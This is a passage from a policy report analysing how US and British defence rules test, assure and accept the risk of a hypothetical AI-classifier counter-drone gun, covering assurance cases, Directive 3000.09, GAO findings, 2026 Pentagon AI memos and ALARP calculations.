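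The attacks in live-fire tests address this problem but don't produce a comparable number. If a team of skilled attackers fails for three months, the programme learns that the gun withstands the attacks that team thought of. Another team might succeed in a day. The gun's engineers should therefore report a rate for ordinary traffic and, separately, a description of the attacks that testers tried, how long they spent and what they knew about the model. Combining the two into one number would make the result look more precise than it is.

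### When the company retrains the model

The 600,000 trials are evidence about one set of weights, and retraining changes the weights. If the system were retrained monthly, repeating all the trials each time would take 7.2 million trials a year.

Earlier trials of the transponder circuit still count if the circuit hasn't changed. Testers can also run stored recordings through the new classifier in hours, but this can only show whether old errors have returned. DoD recommends keeping test data from a system's whole development and seeking broader evidence than tests of a single version can provide. The gun's programme could also retrain the classifier less often, since one carefully tested update a year may be safer than 12 that nobody has time to examine.

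### Assurance cases

Engineers can use an assurance case to combine evidence from live trials, simulations, proofs and attacks. It states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for DoD. Its authors come from DoD's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

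The main claim is always that the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk, throughout its life, as long as it stays within a defined scope. The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The developers describe the need, the system and its scope. They define the claims, decide what evidence each one requires, and plan how to maintain assurance later.
2. **Establish.** They test the system, fix problems, check the fixes and submit the case for review and acceptance.
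3. **Maintain.** They monitor the system, control changes such as retraining, investigate incidents and reassess the system at regular intervals.

Kapusta and colleagues take most of their risk terms from MIL-STD-882E but widen "harm" to include effects on society and on the mission. They also drop the word "unintentional" from the definition of a mishap. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw would therefore be easier to count as a mishap than under the standard, as would the destruction of a parked aircraft by a drone that got past the gun.

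For the gun, the main claim might depend on these smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The airfield's traffic matches the stated scope | Air traffic records | A new hospital opens |
| The gun wrongly fires in fewer than 5 in a million ordinary engagements | Live trials, simulation and tests of each safeguard | The safeguards fail together |
| An enemy can't raise that rate much | Attacks by testers | The enemy has an idea that the testers missed |
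| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by the right official | The official sees "Serious" but not the number of trials |
| All this stays true after updates | Retests and monitoring | The company changes the model without notice |

The main claim is true only if all five of these claims are true. If they can fail independently, an official who is 95% confident in each should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. An official can see this when the case is set out, but not from a single cell in a risk matrix.

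The argument for the framework begins with the dangers that separate reviews can miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe security staff who test only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a deceptive input could make the robot move dangerously. The argument is convincing, but a shared case would reveal the missing evidence about deceptive inputs only if someone had thought to include a claim about them.

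The next step, from evidence to confidence, is weaker. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence", which concerns the evidence. But a system counts as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence and have accepted the case. People can be confident for bad reasons, so an official impressed by 300 trials without a failure could make the gun "assured" while its failure rate might still be one in 100.

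The framework also lets developers set the criteria by which others express their confidence, and it does not prescribe an acceptable level of risk. This flexibility lets it cover many kinds of system, but the company developing the gun would benefit from easy criteria. DoD should set the failure rate, the confidence level and the definition of a valid trial in the contract, before anyone sees a result.

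Under the framework, developers repeat the second phase until they obtain acceptance, with no step for deciding that a system should never enter service. Repetition also makes a lucky pass more likely. A gun that fires wrongly once in 100 engagements has about a 5% chance of completing a set of 300 trials without an error. If the developer repeated the set after each change, and none of the changes helped, there would be about an even chance of at least one error-free set within 14 attempts. The case should therefore include every failed set, and the programme should decide in advance how many failures would end the project.

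The third phase is the most valuable for AI, because it makes assurance depend on continued checks. But monitoring can't confirm a very low failure rate. Even if the gun completed all 200 engagements of its life without a wrongful firing, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.5% per engagement, 3,000 times the permitted rate. Staff would learn more from recording wrong labels that the operator or the transponder check caught, since these are much more common than shootdowns.

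Kapusta and colleagues expect clear, consistent requirements to speed up the fielding of AI. They report no trial of the framework, so this is still a prediction, and they acknowledge that practical use requires more detail. A case can also end up presenting only favourable evidence, because the people who write it want approval. One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the case against the gun and give both cases to the official who decides.

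### GAO's findings on testing policy

Many of these measures depend on testers joining a programme early, when they can still influence the contract and the data. GAO compared DoD's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The audit covered weapon systems in general and didn't assess methods for AI.

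GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent needs, but they were largely missing from the policies for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending. The policies of the Army, Navy and Air Force added little. GAO also examined eight programmes, and officials from nearly half of them said they hadn't asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers reported that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. For the gun, such a delay would leave testers without the training data for a year.

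GAO made 13 recommendations. The table gives DoD's responses from the report, with completion dates as of March 2026 from the web page for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025):

| Who has to act | Number | Response | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD's research and operational testing offices | 3 | Partly agreed | End of 2026 |
| Air Force | 3 | Agreed | End of 2026 |
| Army | 3 | Agreed | End of 2027 |
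| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one | End of 2027 for two, no date for the third |
| DoD's acquisition office | 1 | Agreed | January 2028 |

The Navy rejected a recommendation to put formal agreements with users into its test plans, because it already has a policy that programmes should work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this policy isn't the same as an agreed process for getting feedback throughout testing. GAO has the better argument, because an operator who sees the gun's display only once, at the end of testing, can't help redesign it.

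DoD also asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations. GAO agreed that DoD should weigh costs but provided no estimate. This omission matters because GAO took its four practices from companies that want to deliver products quickly, and faster test cycles don't by themselves produce the evidence needed for a lethal system.

GAO was finishing the report when DoD overhauled acquisition in November 2025, and GAO didn't assess the changes, which include less oversight of testing. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. DoD agreed that testers should help shape acquisition strategies, but said its testing policy couldn't require this until the acquisition office changed its rules. The schedule conflicts with that reasoning, because the testing offices plan to finish their revision by the end of 2026, about a year before the acquisition office expects to finish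 changing its rules.

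## Who may accept the remaining risk, and by what rule

Testing can show how likely the counter-drone gun is to shoot down a helicopter, but somebody still has to decide whether to take that risk. In the United States, the remaining risk is acceptable when an official of the right rank accepts it. In Britain, an official accepts the risk too, but only after the programme has shown that it satisfies a rule.

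### Who signs in the United States

DoD's 5000-series instructions, which govern acquisition, tie the official's rank to the risk level:

| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Users' representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a whole military service | Must formally agree |
| Serious | A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Must formally agree |
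| Medium or Low | The programme manager | Takes part, but need not formally agree |

In its November 2025 overhaul, DoD began replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who will presumably take over the Serious risks.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a single gun may need several risk acceptances, such as one for a live-fire test and another for fielding. For the rest of the system's life, the government keeps the supporting documents and the exact configuration, which for a classifier should include the weights.

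The Department of Defense requires the users' representative to be at the same level as the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for one to overrule the other. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. For fielding, the 2012 text requires a command designated through JCIDS, the department's former requirements process. The department abolished JCIDS in 2025, so the services need another way to choose that command. At the airfield, the representative could object on behalf of the gun's crew. Nobody in the process represents the air ambulance's crew, the passengers on passing airliners or the townspeople.

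The period over which engineers calculate a probability can determine who may accept the risk. The gun's risk at the airfield is Serious over one year and High over 20. A program executive officer could accept a Serious risk, but a High risk would go to the head of acquisition. DoD should set the exposure period in the contract, before anyone knows which period would give the more convenient rating.

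When a known risk rises after fielding, a more senior official may have to accept it anew. If the new hospital increased low-flying helicopters at dusk from two a year to 100, the yearly chance of a shootdown would rise from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200, making the risk High. Because acceptance must come before exposure, the airfield should keep the gun off at dusk until the head of acquisition decides whether to accept the risk.

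MIL-STD-882E requires each risk to be reduced to the "lowest acceptable level". It defines "acceptable" by what the authority will accept, so the requirement gives that official no independent criterion for accepting a risk.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by ...". Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under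 secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

There are four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, if they target only objects and the attack is either time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defence
- operator-supervised weapons that target only objects and defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard
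- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a drone jammer might

The gun's status depends on its mode and on what its operator can do:

| Version of the gun | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Mode A only | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Mode B at the airfield, with an operator who can stop it in time | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if used against time-critical or saturation attacks |
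| Mode B, with nobody able to stop it in time | Autonomous | Yes |
| Mode B, also set to fire at intruders on foot | Autonomous | Yes |

A gun with both modes counts as autonomous, so adding mode A to a mode B gun doesn't exempt it from the review. Adding a stop button might, if the gun then counts as supervised. For that, its design must let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the gun fires half a second after the classifier produces a label, no operator could press the button in time, and the programme shouldn't claim the exemption.

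The exemption for defending installations is reasonable on grounds of speed, because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But the exemption depends on the weapon's intended target, and the gun is just as dangerous to a passing helicopter whether or not that target is a drone.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition approval and risk acceptance. The directive also calls for acquisition guidance that has programmes record why an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. For the gun, this record should include the time between the label and the shot.

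When a review does take place, the officials check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they also check that somebody is monitoring changes in the system's surroundings, input data and use. This monitoring would cover the new hospital, which the standard's list of things to watch could miss.

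None of these checks includes a maximum failure rate. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive doesn't set a threshold, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. DoD has therefore recognised that a threshold would be useful.

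The review seems to have been rare. Breaking Defense quoted a statement that no system had been required to go through it, and noted that either no programme had met the conditions for review or any that had met them had received a waiver. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that DoD was staying quiet about reviews.

### Changes ordered and proposed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't mention the senior review or the exemptions, but it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could easily include a review by three senior officials. The update is due in early September, so a programme should check which edition is in force before it relies on an exemption in the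 2023 text.

The same order requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with risk acceptance, since an official can't accept the risk of a retrained classifier if nobody has reported the retraining.

Proposals for the new text differ. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. A program that assigned drones as targets to guns at ten airfields would then fall under the directive along with the guns. That seems right, because an error in the program could affect all ten airfields at once. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more limited update of the definitions.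 Senator Ruben Gallego asked in a published letter how DoD would protect its own troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries under a rapid revision.

In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version followed on 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

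*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) summarises the September rules. Several would affect the gun directly:

| Rule | Effect on the gun |
|---|---|
| If an authority doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office | An official who wants more winter tests has to defend the wait |
| Authorities use interim or conditional approvals when tests support "low or manageable risk" | The airfield might get the gun for summer only |
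| Services don't repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk | Somebody must decide whether each retrained classifier is a material change |

The task force will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments. If one airfield found that the classifier fails in snow, the others could learn of it quickly. But they shouldn't copy that airfield's probability estimate, because each airfield has different air traffic.

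Recording the harm from delay is sensible, since an airfield without the gun is exposed to drones. But an official who refuses must write a justification and send it to the task force, while one who approves gets no comparable attention unless an aircraft crashes. The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety, but an official with 29 days gone may be tempted to call a risk "manageable". A fairer form would have separate boxes for the expected harm from waiting and from approving, with the evidence for each.

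### The British rule

British practice starts from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

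Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard for contracts, applies this idea to military equipment. In the 2007 edition, a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) when the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cost includes "the loss of defence capability" as well as money, so the ministry doesn't have to give up a useful weapon to remove a tiny risk.

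The evidence goes into a safety case, a type of assurance case that must contain an argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A duty holder, a senior person who is personally accountable for risks to life, then decides whether to operate the system.

ALARP can settle whether an operator must check the system's labels, a question the American matrix leaves open. Suppose that in mode B every wrong label leads to a shootdown, that each airliner carries 200 people and each air ambulance four, and that traffic matches the airfield's ConOps. Mode B would then cause about 0.41 expected deaths a year, and mode A about 0.02, because the operator catches 19 wrong labels in 20. At £2 million for each death prevented, roughly the figure in British government appraisals, the operator's check is worth about £780,000 a year. If five operators cost £300,000 a year, the ministry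 has to employ them, unless the time they take to check labels would let too many drones through.

A second camera is a less clear case. It would cost £3 million and prevent 90% of the remaining shootdowns, saving about 0.37 lives over 20 years, worth about £730,000. The cost is about four times the benefit. Neither the Act nor the standard fixes a ratio, so whether four times is "grossly" disproportionate is a matter of judgement. British safety regulators expect a higher ratio for larger risks, and assessors often use values between 2 and 10.

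ALARP also needs an upper limit, because without one a very large risk could be accepted if it were too expensive to reduce. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests limits on the annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's interest. These are guidelines for civilian workplaces and public hazards, but an assessor can still compare the gun's risk with them.

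### What JSP 936 adds for AI

The Ministry of Defence published the first part of its directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The directive leaves the existing safety rules in place, so a learned classifier still needs a safety case and its risks must still be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

JSP 936 adds a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation and an assessment of ethical risk alongside the safety work. Projects with higher ethical risk need more senior approval. The American system similarly ties the approver's rank to the level of risk.

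The directive implements five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The 2022 policy also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". For mode B, the programme would have to explain what that involvement is. At an airfield with little traffic, it might be enough for a commander to choose the hours and the firing zone, but the phrase is vague enough that others could disagree.

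JSP 936 doesn't solve the problem of putting numbers on the risk. To show whether a precaution such as a camera is worth its cost, engineers need the classifier's error rate, but tests may show only that it is below 1 in 100. Almost every precaution looks worthwhile if they use that upper bound, but few do if they use their best estimate. The safety case should show both calculations, and the duty holder should ask for cheap precautions whichever calculation is right.

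### The gun under both systems

| Situation | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Airfield, mode A | Serious, counted per year. A program executive officer accepts the risk with the users' agreement | The duty holder needs a safety case and a decision on the second camera |
| Airfield, mode B | High. The head of acquisition accepts it. Senior review too, unless an operator can stop the gun in time | The programme must show why the operators of mode A are not reasonably practicable |
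| City at war, mode A | High, for both a shootdown and stray shells. The head of acquisition accepts both | A new safety case, which has to count the attacks the gun would stop |

The programme manager cannot approve any of these alone under either system. It is quicker to determine who can under the American system, because once the engineers have a rating, they can look up the official in the table of authorities. The British system provides more information about the design, because somebody has to list the precautions the programme rejected and explain why it rejected them.

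### An urgent request in wartime

Suppose drones attack the city every night and its commander asks for the gun within two weeks. The engineers estimate at least a 1 in 20 chance each year that the gun will shoot down a helicopter.

In the American system, the urgent-need process can speed up the request, but the head of acquisition must still accept the High risks and the users' representative must agree. If the commander wants mode B, the exemption may not apply, because it covers the defence of installations and platforms, and it isn't clear that a city counts as either. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. This waives only the review and its approvals, so the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement still apply. A board created in 2026 to waive internal requirements may be another route.

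British assessors would first look at who bears the risk. If 20 helicopter crews share the 1,000 flights over the city equally, each crew makes 50 flights a year, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being shot down on each. A crew member's yearly risk from the gun alone is about 1 in 400. That is above the civilian guideline for workers, so the duty holder would need exceptional reasons to go ahead, and stopping nightly attacks on a city would probably be one.

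ALARP still applies after that decision. The gun's crew could get the helicopters' flight times by radio, at almost no cost, and hold fire when one is due. The duty holder would have to insist on this unless the radio link seriously weakened the defence. The second camera may take six months to arrive, so leaving it out can be ALARP now, but not once the camera is in the warehouse. An urgent safety case should therefore have an expiry date.

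War doesn't remove all legal scrutiny either. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed claims to proceed after one British tank mistakenly fired on another in Iraq. The claimants argued that the ministry should have provided identification equipment and better recognition training beforehand. A ministry that sent the gun out without a radio link could face a similar argument.

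### The argument for authority

A commander can weigh the danger of not having the weapon, which the risk matrix leaves out. Suppose the drones kill ten people a month and the gun would prevent half of those deaths, saving 60 lives a year. A 1 in 20 annual chance of losing a helicopter with four people aboard adds 0.2 expected deaths a year. Refusing the gun because the shootdown risk is High would be a terrible decision.

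No rule written in peacetime could anticipate every trade-off of this kind, and the person on the spot often has the best information about the attacks. DoD relies on this reasoning for drones over its own bases, and its *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* stresses that commanders on the ground have the discretion to defend their airspace. The White House memorandum likewise keeps commanders responsible for AI, and CFR notes that it places accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

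The main objection is that the official may judge both the benefit and the risk poorly. A commander under attack has good reason to overestimate what the gun will do, and an acquisition executive may gain from delivering it on time. The 60 lives saved are also an estimate, and one less tested than the classifier's error rate. If the gun stopped only one drone in 500, it would save about 0.24 lives a year, barely more than it took. Giving the official this authority works well only if the official sees evidence for the benefit as well as the risk, and somebody can later check whether the benefit appeared.

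### The argument for a criterion

Neither the people in the helicopter nor the people living under the stray shells chose the official. A democracy partly addresses this, because voters choose a government, which appoints the officials and can dismiss them. The White House makes this argument when it describes a chain of accountability from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. But if the city is in another country, its residents have no vote in that government, so Gallego's question about host-country civilians is hardest to answer for them.

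A criterion gives such people some protection that doesn't depend on who holds the job. They, or a court, can ask whether an easy precaution was available and why nobody took it. The criterion also protects the official, who can refuse a request by citing the rule, without appearing timid.

The objection to a criterion is that people can satisfy it on paper. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A contractor who is sure that the classifier works could write the same kind of document, and could excuse its gaps by saying that nobody can interpret the weights.

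An ALARP calculation also needs a value for a life, a ratio of cost to benefit that counts as "grossly" disproportionate, and an estimate of lost capability. The ministry that wants the gun supplies all three. ALARP would protect outsiders better if somebody outside the programme set those figures before the tests began. A commander could still exceed the limit in an emergency, for a fixed number of days and with a written estimate of the lives at stake on each side. The law of war, rather than ALARP or the authority to accept risk, determines when a commander may cause harm on purpose.

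## How binding the guidance is and how far it is followed

Very little of the American practice described so far comes from statute. Most of the rules for the counter-drone gun come from DoD, which can change or waive them without asking Congress.

### Statute, policy, contract and advice

The US instruments differ in where their force comes from:

| Source of the duty | Instruments | Who can lift the duty |
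|---|---|---|
| Statute | The annual defence authorisation acts; the law on using non-government standards; the law on operational testing of major weapons | Congress, or an official whom the statute allows to grant waivers |
| Presidential order | The White House's AI memorandum of June 2026 | The President |
| DoD policy | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons; the instructions on acquisition, engineering, testing, cybersecurity and software; the manual for operational and live-fire testers; memoranda from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The official who issued it, a superior or, since January 2026, a waiver board |
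| Contract | MIL-STD-882E's definitions and general requirements; any optional task or outside standard that the contract cites | The government, by changing the contract |
| None: advice only | The guides on programme risk, AI cybersecurity, software safety and developmental testing; the Responsible AI Toolkit; the advice on writing a ConOps; the appendices of MIL-STD-882E | Nobody needs to |

The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E is policy for DoD's own engineers and a contract term for the company that builds the weapon. The example probability bands are in an appendix, so they are only advice to both.

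DoD policy also sets who can accept High and Serious risks, so DoD could give that authority to someone more junior by changing the policy. The law on operational testing is harder to avoid, because it requires realistic tests before a major weapon goes into full-rate production. But an airfield gun would probably be too small a programme to count as major, and the law sets no failure rate.

### The ethical principles and the tenets

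DoD's commitments on AI ethics are policy in form but work more like advice. The Secretary of Defense adopted five principles by memorandum in February 2020, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 14 October 2026. Applied to the gun, they might mean the following:

| Principle | What DoD wants | Example for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | A named commander answers for the use of mode B |
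| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Engineers check whether the classifier errs more often on air ambulances |
| Traceable | Staff understand the system and can audit its data and design | The company records the date of every training image |
| Reliable | The system has defined uses, and staff test it for them throughout its life | Testers try it in snow before the first winter |
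| Governable | Staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | The operator can stop the gun in time |

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six "tenets" for putting them into practice. The tenets cover governance, users' trust in AI, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan, known as the Pathway, divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned these to DoD organisations. DoD calls the whole approach Responsible AI.

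Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the tenets as a memo and "not a department instruction" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That is correct, but their vagueness is probably a bigger weakness than their form. DoD's January 2026 AI strategy is also a memo, but staff will find it harder to ignore because it gives named offices tasks and deadlines. The principles are too general for anyone to prove a breach. "Equitable", for example, does not specify whether the gun's classifier may err twice as often on air ambulances as on airliners, or ten times as often.

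### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out the strategy in a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 9 January. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven fast-paced projects, whose leaders must show progress every month.

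He also orders staff to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorisations to operate, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This can be read two ways. A blocker to testing might be a contractor who takes a year to give testers its data, and removing that blocker would make the gun safer. But the word "other" implies that testing and certification are among the policies that inhibit experimentation and fielding, in which case a winter test of the gun would itself be a blocker.

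The under secretary for research and engineering sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which may waive any requirement that isn't statutory. The memo contains no criteria for granting a waiver, doesn't require a written reason or an expiry date, and gives safety staff no role.

Read literally, the memo extends the board's power to every DoD policy in the first table, including the senior review of autonomous weapons and the instruction that calls for MIL-STD-882E. Directive 3000.09 already lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review, but only for an urgent military need. The memo doesn't state whether the board can grant the same waiver without such a need. DoD should settle this before the programme for a mode B gun seeks a waiver from the board instead of the Deputy Secretary.

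The under secretary also has safety duties, including a part in the senior review, and has been in charge of DoD's AI office since August 2025. The same official therefore has to judge whether a safeguard is needed and whether it takes too long.

Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so it wouldn't normally apply to a small classifier. But if the company had built the gun's classifier on a frontier model, testers staging one engagement every ten minutes, day and night, could complete 4,320 trials in 30 days. If the gun never fired wrongly in those trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 1,400 per engagement. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure over the 200 engagements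 of the gun's life could be as high as 13%, which still rates High.

The deadline is easier to defend for a model that drafts menus. Even then, an airfield that had approved a model for a task would have to check a new version at short notice or use it unchecked.

### The new meaning of "Responsible AI"

The memo's section on "clarifying" Responsible AI doesn't mention the five principles. In it, Hegseth requires models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of suppliers' usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". DoD's AI office had 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", and acquisition staff had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services.

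Hegseth didn't repeal the principles, and GAO still described Responsible AI in October 2026 as DoD's way of implementing them. But the AI office must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, so what the principles mean in practice could change without a formal repeal. Neither of the new conditions requires a model to identify aircraft correctly.

The "any lawful use" clause could also lead people to confuse technical limits with ethical restrictions. A supplier might bar its model from weapons on ethical grounds, or it might warn that the model doesn't work in snow. Both restrict lawful uses, but operators need the warning about snow for safety. Contracts should therefore list technical limits separately, so that nobody deletes them along with the supplier's ethical policy.

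DoD has since provided more detail on neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October 2026 gives buyers model contract language for the White House's "unbiased AI" principles. Compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. They must also get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a large language model complies. DoD could use the same approach for training data and failure rates, which matter far more than neutrality for a gun that uses AI.

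### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve within months, so a force that spends two years approving one will face an enemy with a newer one. Under the strategy, units try systems early, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that DoD now treats barriers to testing and authorisation as "operational risks".

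Much of this is true, because delay can lead to deaths, as it would in the city under nightly drone attack. Some requirements are also outdated or duplicate others, and a programme manager may have no other way to get rid of them.

The argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a language model writes a poor summary, a clerk can correct it, and the developers learn something. With the gun, the developers might first learn of a fault when it kills a helicopter crew. The memo compares delay with imperfect alignment for all military AI, but which risk is greater depends on the system, the threat and the reason for the delay, since two weeks might be spent waiting for a test in snow or for a missing signature.

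### The case against the waivers

The main objection to the board is that it reverses the burden of proof. Normally a programme must meet a requirement unless it can justify leaving it out. Once a board exists to remove requirements, each one lasts only until somebody complains about it, and its defenders then have to show that it is worth the time. Everyone can see the delay a test causes, but it is harder to show that the test prevented an accident.

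The objection applies to more than the board. Oversight and speed can go together, as when a shared store of test recordings lets engineers check each new classifier overnight, and treating them as opposites ignores such cases. An "any lawful use" clause moves the job of managing risk from suppliers to the government, and contracting officers have to judge "objectivity" without a method. All this requires more judgement from DoD's acquisition staff, even though retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced their number.

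MIL-STD-882E already lets programmes tailor its tasks, and Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver. But the contract records any tailoring, and the directive specifies who can grant a waiver and for what reason. The board's waivers would be much easier to defend if each one listed the hazards it affects, expired after a fixed time and went to the official who accepts the risk. Otherwise, an official could accept the gun's risk as Serious without knowing that the board had waived the winter test that the rating relies on.

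Hegseth's choice of measurements makes the problem worse. The AI office must track how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and these figures are meant to guide funding. The memo does not require a count of errors or near misses. A team that skips a test will therefore score better on speed, and its other scores will fall only if the omission later reduces use or harms a mission.

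### What GAO found

GAO began its review in September 2024 at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee to find out how far DoD follows its own Responsible AI guidance. It surveyed ten DoD components about one AI project each between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The components were the five military services, two commands and three agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition, which is close to what the gun's classifier does.

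Ten officials answered, one for each project:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements for the project | Four said they were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Oversight bodies in the component's guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
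| Oversight activities in the component's guidance | Seven had taken steps towards them |

The six officials who had identified risks may well come from the better-run projects. Anyone who looks carefully at a target recognition system will find risks, so an official who reports none may not have looked. The answers on requirements and monitoring are more worrying. If nobody knows whether staff will monitor the gun, nobody has planned how to notice changes such as the first snow or a new hospital. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams might still make such plans.

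GAO's ten projects can't show how common these problems are. DoD had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO didn't pick the ten at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The survey is still evidence of a problem, because at least four projects had requirements that their own officials considered out of line with the tenets. These answers are more believable than the favourable ones, since officials have little reason to make their own projects look bad. The survey ended almost five months before Hegseth signed the strategy, so it can't show what the strategy changed. GAO could find out by surveying the same projects again.

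The survey also covered the tenets, not MIL-STD-882E, so it does not show how often programmes use the risk matrix correctly or get the right official to accept a risk.

GAO's findings about DoD's central staff don't depend on the sample. The office that runs Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. In April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four components said they had problems in that period that the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

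Two of the components' comments would apply directly to the gun. A Marine Corps official reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where much of the data on enemy drones would be. An Air Force official complained that suppliers of proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. More staff would help with making the tools available, but getting suppliers to reveal more requires better contracts.

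GAO recommended that DoD write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. DoD agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out older recommendations on AI, which would make them legally binding.

### What Congress has enacted

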